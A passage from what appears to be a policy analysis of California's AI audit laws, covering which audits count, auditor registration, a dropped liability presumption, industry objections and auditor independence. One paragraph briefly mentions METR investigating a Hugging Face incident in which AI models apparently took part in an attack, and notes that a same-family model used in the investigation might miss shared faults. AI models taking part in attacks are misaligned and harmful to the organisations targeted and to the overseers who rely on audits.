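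Neither law depends on release, so both could apply to audits of in-house models. Suppose the example company hires an auditor to check whether it reviewed its safeguards before the April rollout, as it promised in its SB 53 framework. That is a covered AI audit, because SB 53 requires the company to follow its framework. A test of whether the agent can break into computers probably is not, unless it also checks a safeguard that the law requires. In both cases the company chooses whether to be audited.

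An Illinois audit is harder to classify. From 2028, Illinois will require the same company to hire an auditor, who may do most of the work in San Francisco. Registered auditors must list the California laws under which they work, which suggests that "state law" in AB 1405 means California law. An auditor who checked compliance only with Illinois law might then not need to register, while one who also checked compliance with California law would.

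An earlier version of SB 813 offered companies a stronger incentive to volunteer for audits. According to the bill history on CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) page, courts would have presumed that a developer had taken reasonable care if an approved organisation had certified its model. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence but not conclusive. The presumption could have protected a company whose auditor had missed a serious fault. It would also have done little to encourage audits of in-house models, since companies face few injury claims over models that outsiders can't use.

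Another new California law requires operators of companion chatbots to submit to independent child safety audits, according to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) groups California with Connecticut and Virginia as states "imposing" an auditing framework. However, California has so far imposed no audit requirement on frontier developers, even those that use an unreleased model to design its successor.

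Business groups objected even to the register. At a hearing on AB 1405, a representative of the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill premature because AI auditing lacks objective standards, according to Citizen Portal. She warned that a register without clear standards would lead to audits of inconsistent quality. The concern is reasonable, and the final law requires auditors to follow recognised industry standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available". But standards are unlikely to develop if nobody carries out audits, and the lead time gives auditors two years to work on them.

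Independence may be harder to achieve than the rules suggest, because testing frontier models is expensive. *California is deciding who may verify AI* reports that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident used about $400,000 in credits for running AI models. OpenAI provided the credits for free, and the investigators used a model from the same family as those that took part in the attack. Free credits don't depend on the result, so they would probably satisfy SB 813's rule on payment. But an auditor that couldn't afford to work without them might hesitate to offend the company, and a model from the same family might miss faults it shares with the models under investigation.

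Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that the two laws are a first step towards requiring audits and that 2027 will be "the year of the AI audit". If California adds an audit requirement, it will already have a definition of audits and rules for auditors that do not depend on a model's release. Lawmakers would still have to decide whether the state receives the auditor's report and whether the auditor can choose which internal models to examine.
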